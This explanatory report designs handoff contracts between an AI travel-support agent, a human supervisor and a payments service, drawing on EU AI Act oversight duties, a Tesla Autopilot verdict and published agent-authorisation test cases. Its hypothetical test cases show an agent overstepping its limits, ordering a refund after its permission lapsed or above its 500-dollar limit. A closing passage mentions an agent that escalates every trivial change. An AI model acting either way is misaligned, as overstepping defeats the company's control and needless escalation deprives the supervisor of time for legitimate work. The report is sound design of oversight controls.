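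Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The cruise supervisor would have the authority but not the competence or training. Because the duty falls on the deployer, the failure would be the company's, not hers.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A travel refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the company wouldn't have to follow the two articles, but could use them as a checklist.

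Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of cases per person. A company could appoint a trained supervisor with full authority and then give her 200 cases an hour. It might be hard to call that effective oversight or necessary support, but a court or regulator would have to decide where the limit lies.

### How a jury divided the fault

In April 2019, a man in Key Largo, Florida, drove a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. He had bent down to pick up his phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside it and severely injured her boyfriend.

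In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay the victims about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, according to CBT News. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two main criticisms of the design, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't intended for and that it did too little to make sure they paid attention. The jury apparently agreed. Like the NTSB after Tempe, it treated inattention both as the driver's failure and as something the company should have planned for.

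Tesla's appeal of the verdict was still pending in autumn 2026. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct wasn't bad enough to justify punitive damages. The victims' side answered in September 2026 that the jury had enough evidence of defects and of a driver misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

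Dividing fault this way protects outsiders better than it protects the operator. Marquette Law School points out that if the driver himself had sued Tesla and the percentages had been the same, he would have recovered nothing in most US states, because he bore most of the fault.

The case concerns a dangerous product and a death, so we can't use it to predict how a court would treat a wrong refund. The customer can claim from the travel company either way. But the company, its supplier and the supervisor may still argue about who caused the mistake, and then it will matter what each of them knew about the supervisor's situation and whether they could have changed it.

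### What to confirm before authority passes

The supervisor has permission to approve the refund because her role allows refunds of up to 2,000 dollars. The contract should also require confirmation that she is able to make the decision before the company transfers it to her.

| What to confirm | How to check it for the refund | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Her free minutes before the deadline cover reading, checking and acting | Give her only the part that fits |
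| Access | She opens the fare documents and the payments service accepts her login | Restore access before she accepts the decision |
| Understanding | She explains why the customer is owed 1,200 dollars and what would change that amount | Let her question the evidence or call a specialist |
| Skill | She has handled an air-fare refund before, in practice or in training | Find a colleague who has |
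| Freedom to refuse | She can reject the refund or return the case, and knows how | Leave the decision with someone who can |

If she needs three minutes to read the note, ten to check the fare documents and two to record a decision, deciding on the refund would take 15 minutes, and at 16:50 she has ten. She does have time to read the note and call the customer, so she could accept the call and leave the refund blocked until a colleague who knows air fares is free.

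Software can check her login and count her open cases, but it can't determine whether she understands the fare rules. If it asked her to tick a box marked "I have understood", she would soon do so without thinking. A short explanation in her own words is harder to give without thinking, but it takes time she is short of. The company could require it only for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

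The company should keep the results of these checks with the decision, along with what she could see at the time and how long she had. Suppose she approves the refund and the fare turns out to have been 700 dollars. If the record shows that she had the fare documents open for ten minutes, she has to explain the mistake. If it shows that she asked for them and nobody gave her access, whoever left her in charge without them has to explain it.

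## What does a complete handoff contract look like when written out?

The travel company could base its contract on existing sources. AWS describes the package an agent should send to whoever takes over its task. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) provides a form for authorising an agent to work in a business process. Tomašev and colleagues list the terms both sides should agree on before one takes on a task.

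### What existing templates include

The AWS package contains the task, the work done, stored material, the reason for the handoff and a version number, which lets a receiver reject a package in the wrong format. The supervisor would learn from such a package why she has the case, but not necessarily that an email goes out at 17:30. AWS also calls for software to reassign a task or notify a person when a wait exceeds a set time, because two agents can wait for each other indefinitely while each appears to be working normally.

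Holmström's "delegation contract" is an internal record, not a legal agreement. Its eleven main fields cover the agent's objective, its authority, the evidence it needs before acting, and how someone can suspend it. In the article's example, a billing agent may send a standard reply about an invoice but may not waive a fee. If the account records contradict each other, a person takes over. Managers sign the contract for a whole process before the agent starts work, so it could include the travel agent's 500-dollar limit but not a promise the agent makes to a customer weeks later.

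Tomašev and colleagues want the contract to protect both sides by providing compensation if someone cancels the task and allowing renegotiation after unforeseen events. It can also name a backup agent that takes over automatically if the first one misses a checkpoint. They describe these terms for a future market in which agents bid for work, but don't supply a filled-in contract.

| What the contract should state | AWS package | Delegation contract | Delegation framework |
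|---|---|---|---|
| Work already done | Yes | No | Progress reports |
| Authority | No | Permitted and prohibited actions, limits | Role, boundaries, level of autonomy |
| Blockers in this case | No | Only general conditions for acting | Only general conditions for acting |
| In-flight actions | No | No | No separate term |
| Promises to outsiders | No | No | No, only duties between the two parties |
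| Fallback | Reassign the task or notify a person | Control returns to a person | Backup agent |
| Acceptance by the receiver | Can reject a malformed package | No, managers approve the process | Both sides agree before work starts |

Other proposals fill some of these gaps. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) includes blockers and the next action in a handoff, and reassigns the task only after the receiver accepts. The protocol is a draft, although two working versions pass the same tests. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) adds references to obligations and a list of unresolved items, and requires each receiver to obtain its own authority and recheck the evidence. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026), which concerns AI tools for teachers, proposes recording how someone can contest or repair a change made along the way, but this has not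 been built or tested.

### The supervisor's contract

The agent offers the following contract at 16:40. "Enforced" means software can refuse an action that breaks the entry, provided every service involved checks that entry. "Informs" means the entry works only if someone reads it and acts on it.

| Field | Entry | Enforced or informs |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Principal: the travel company. Sender: the support agent. Receiver: the duty supervisor, or the second supervisor from 17:00 | Enforced: nobody else can accept |
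| Reason | The 1,200-dollar refund exceeds the agent's limit of 500 dollars | Informs |
| State of the work | Known: two nearer hotels are full, the airline refused to rebook, and the customer has had no refund yet. Unknown: why the airline refused | Informs |
| Moment of transfer | When a supervisor accepts in the case record. Until then, the agent is in charge | Enforced |
| Authority gained | To decide on the refund, within the supervisor's own limit of 2,000 dollars and only to the original card. To change the email and the room booking | Enforced |
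| Authority lost | The agent can't issue refunds after 16:40. Its other permissions for the case end when a supervisor accepts | Enforced |
| Data | Copied: name, phone number, booking, amount, room details, "no stairs". On request: fare documents, full conversation | Enforced for data on request, but nobody can recall a copy |
| Blocker B1 | STOP. Do not pay the 1,200 dollars until a supervisor named above approves this amount for this booking. Until then, keep the refund prepared and tell the customer that the decision is pending | Payment: enforced. Message to the customer: informs |
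| In-flight action | Email to the hotel at 17:30. The scheduler holds it on acceptance. The supervisor releases, replaces or deletes it by 17:25, and phones the hotel if the scheduler hasn't confirmed the hold by 17:20 | Hold: enforced. The rest: informs |
| Existing effect | The hotel holds a room until 18:00 | Informs |
| Obligation 1 | Owed to the customer: a call by 17:00. Met when the phone log shows the call | Informs, though software can send a reminder |
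| Obligation 2 | Owed to the customer if a supervisor approves: 1,200 dollars by 22:00. Met when the payments service issues a receipt | Informs, though software can send a reminder |
| Fallback | If nobody has accepted, the agent calls the customer at 16:55, offers the case to the second supervisor at 17:00, checks the email at 17:25 and confirms the room at 17:55. The refund stays blocked | Enforced: the agent has permission only for these steps |
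| Evidence of acceptance | The supervisor's name, the time and the items accepted, followed by the agent's confirmation that it has stopped. To accept the refund decision, she must also open the fare documents and explain the amount | Record and access: enforced. Understanding: informs |
| Anything not listed | The customer-service manager on duty | Software can notify the manager, but can't make the manager act |

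The agent shouldn't fill in the authority rows itself. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), the control software works out which actions a receiver may take, instead of relying on what the sender claims. If the agent wrote by mistake that the supervisor could approve 5,000 dollars, the payments service should still refuse anything above 2,000. The contract only displays these permissions, and the services enforce the ones in the company's own records.

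Song also asks senders to separate known facts from hypotheses, as the entry on the state of the work does. The agent may suspect that the airline refused because of the ticket type, but the supervisor shouldn't repeat this to the customer as fact.

A fixed label such as "B1" lets later notes refer to the blocker without rewording it. Song never reuses a retired rule's label, so an old record can't appear to refer to a new rule. When the supervisor approves the refund, the log entry can read "B1 lifted at 17:10 for 1,200 dollars on this booking", with her name.

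### The payments service's contract

After approving the refund, the supervisor sends the payments service a shorter contract. She keeps the case and hands over only the payment.

| Field | Entry | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Sender: the duty supervisor. Receiver: the payments service | The agent is no longer a party |
| Moment of transfer | When the service accepts the order | Only one action passes |
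| Authority gained | One refund of 1,200 dollars on this booking, to the original card. It ends on payment or at 22:00, and the service may not pass it on | The service can't choose the amount or the recipient |
| Authority lost | None | The supervisor keeps her authority over the case |
| Data | Booking, amount, reference to the original payment, approval, request identifier | No phone number, room details or conversation |
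| Blocker | B1, lifted by the duty supervisor at 17:10 | The service looks up the approval before paying |
| Obligation | Owed to the travel company: pay or report a problem by 17:30 | The customer's claim is still against the company |
| Fallback | If the payment fails, don't try another card or amount. Tell the supervisor on duty | No interim actions |
| Evidence | Acceptance: the service returns the request identifier. Completion: a receipt | No explanation of the amount |

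The service's contract leaves out the reason for the handoff, the state of the work, the email and the room hold because the service can't act on them. Software can enforce nearly everything that remains. The supervisor's contract leaves much more to its reader, since no program can make her understand a fare or talk usefully with a stranded customer.

### Running the test cases

Wang and colleagues proposed rules for testing agents that act on someone's behalf, and released seven machine-readable test cases with them. Software first marks each condition for an action as passed, failed or unknown. If any condition has failed, the software denies the action. If nothing has failed but someone else has to give permission, it escalates the request. If it lacks information that may still arrive, it puts the action on hold. It allows an action only when every condition has passed.

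Four of the cases test the contract's main parts:

| Test case | Example from the travel case | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expired grant | At 17:12 the agent orders a 300-dollar refund with its old permission | Deny the refund and keep a record of the denial |
| Missing evidence | The payments service can't open the list of earlier refunds on this booking | Hold the payment |
| Insufficient authority | The agent requests the 1,200-dollar refund despite its 500-dollar limit | Block the request and ask someone who can approve it |
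| Replacement agent | The company replaces the agent at 16:45, and the new version tries to call the customer at 16:55 | Deny the call until the new version has its own permission, and keep the promise visible |

The agent's permission to issue refunds ended at 16:40, so the contract requires the service to refuse the 300 dollar refund, even though the amount is below the agent's old limit. The service also mustn't set the money aside for later.

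The payments contract covers a failed payment, but not a failure to open the list of earlier refunds before paying. Song warns against treating a failed search as proof that nothing exists. If the service treated the error as "no earlier refunds", it might refund a customer twice. Wang and colleagues require a hold to specify what ends the wait, how long it may last and what happens then. The contract therefore needs another line: "If the list of earlier refunds is unavailable, wait until it opens. If it is still unavailable at 17:30, ask the supervisor on duty."

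When the list opens, the service has to check every condition again. If the supervisor withdrew her approval at 17:20, the service must refuse the payment even though the list now shows no earlier refund.

The contract also covers cases where the agent lacks authority, because B1 names who can approve the refund. Her approval leads to a new request, which the service checks from the beginning, rather than reviving the agent's blocked one. But in another example by Wang and colleagues, software simply denies a replacement flight that exceeds the agent's budget. A contract should therefore specify which limits someone can lift and which are final.

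Replacing the agent can leave the customer without a call even when the contract passes a test. At 16:55, the software stops the new version from calling and the promise remains on the screen, as they should, but nobody makes the call if neither supervisor has accepted the case. The company has to give the new version its own permission before 16:55 or alert the manager on duty as soon as it withdraws the old agent's permission.

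In one of the remaining cases, someone tries to close a task without the required evidence. For example, the supervisor might mark the travel case "complete" when there is no call in the phone log. Software can catch this because the contract states what counts as evidence for each obligation.

Wang and colleagues report specifications, not results from AI agents. They wrote a small program that applies their rules to the seven cases and produces the expected answers. The program doesn't carry out actions, so it can't show that denying a refund would leave the money where it was. Nobody has independently confirmed that other software would produce the same decisions. Two more cases, on agents competing for the same resource and on disputed facts, exist only as descriptions. Working through the cases by hand can reveal a missing entry, as it did here, but it can't show that a payments service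 would follow the contract.

### What if something isn't in the contract?

Suppose the supervisor accepts only the refund, and at 17:20 the hotel phones to say its lift is broken. The guests need a room they can reach without stairs, but the contract doesn't mention the lift. The company could add a line about lifts, but the next problem might be a lost suitcase or a hotel that has closed.

No contract can list every such event, so it should forbid any action it doesn't permit and give any problem it doesn't otherwise assign to a default holder, here the customer-service manager on duty. The manager's authority to solve the problem is still limited. If a new hotel costs more than the manager may spend, the manager has to find someone who can approve it, and remains responsible for the problem until that person accepts it.

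Holmström's form already names an accountable manager and requires requests outside the agent's scope to go back to a person. Tomašev and colleagues add that the response to a failure should depend on whether someone can undo it. If a reversible task fails, software may automatically give it to another agent, but if the task is critical and irreversible, software should stop the work or bring in a person. They also warn that a task can bounce between agents barely able to do it. In the travel case, the manager should therefore record who has taken on the problem with the lift, so that the next call from the hotel goes straight to that person.

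A default holder can easily end up responsible in name only. During a storm, the manager might receive 80 unlisted problems in an hour and deal with ten. The company would need a deputy for such days, and it could use its record of unlisted problems to improve the contract. For example, if hotels often report broken lifts, the agent should ask about lifts when it reserves a room. None of these proposals includes a test of whether naming a default holder reduces the number of forgotten problems.

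### A short form for small tasks

Many handoffs don't need a full contract. For example, the agent doesn't need one to ask the evening agent to move a customer from seat 14C to 14A, because anyone can undo the change for free until check-in. Tomašev and colleagues propose a "complexity floor" below which an agent skips elaborate delegation procedures, because the overhead would outweigh the value of the task. Holmström doesn't require a full contract for casual use in which a person reviews the result and the AI receives no authority to act for the organisation.

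A full contract pays for itself if:

reduction in the chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the contract

Suppose reading and checking a full contract costs 6 dollars in staff time and lowers the chance of a mistake from 5% to 2%. If a wrong refund costs 1,200 dollars and a wrong seat costs 20 dollars, the expected savings are:

0.03 × 1,200 = 36 dollars

0.03 × 20 = 0.60 dollars

With these invented figures, the full contract is worthwhile for the refund but not for the seat change. The short form for the seat change could read: "Evening agent: move this customer from 14C to 14A by 20:00. You may change this seat once, at no charge. If you haven't accepted by 19:30, the sender will make the change. Anything else goes to the manager on duty."

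The short form still names the receiver, the task, the authority, the deadline, the fallback and the default holder. The company should allow it only if someone can easily undo the action, little money is at stake, and the case has no blocker, in-flight action or open promise. Software can check most of these conditions in the case record and require the full form if any of them isn't met. It should also total the cost of the small tasks in each case, because twenty harmless changes may add up to a large sum.

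Tomašev and colleagues count sending an email to an outsider as irreversible, so the hotel email needs the full form even though it costs nothing to send. They also want certain kinds of task, such as payments and the handling of health data, to have checks that nobody can skip to save time. Even a five-dollar refund would need the payments contract, though software could fill in almost all of it.

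The threshold also shouldn't depend only on what a mistake costs the company. Tomašev and colleagues worry that reliable delegation could become a luxury, so that poorer people have to rely on unchecked agents. A $60 refund may matter little to the travel company but decide whether a customer can pay for a room that night.

Shahid and colleagues follow a similar principle. Their protocol has a small required core and optional parts, such as those for handoffs, reviews and signatures. Nobody has tested the travel company's two forms against each other or against an ordinary note. Experiments support some parts of the forms, such as explicit stop labels and permissions that end with the task, but the choice of fields, the default holder and the threshold for the short form are still guesses.

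A trial would have to count the work these forms create as well as the mistakes they prevent. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how long people spend on reviews and how often an agent escalates a case when the rules don't require it. Without these measures, an agent that sent every seat change to the supervisor would look safe even if it left her no time for the refund.
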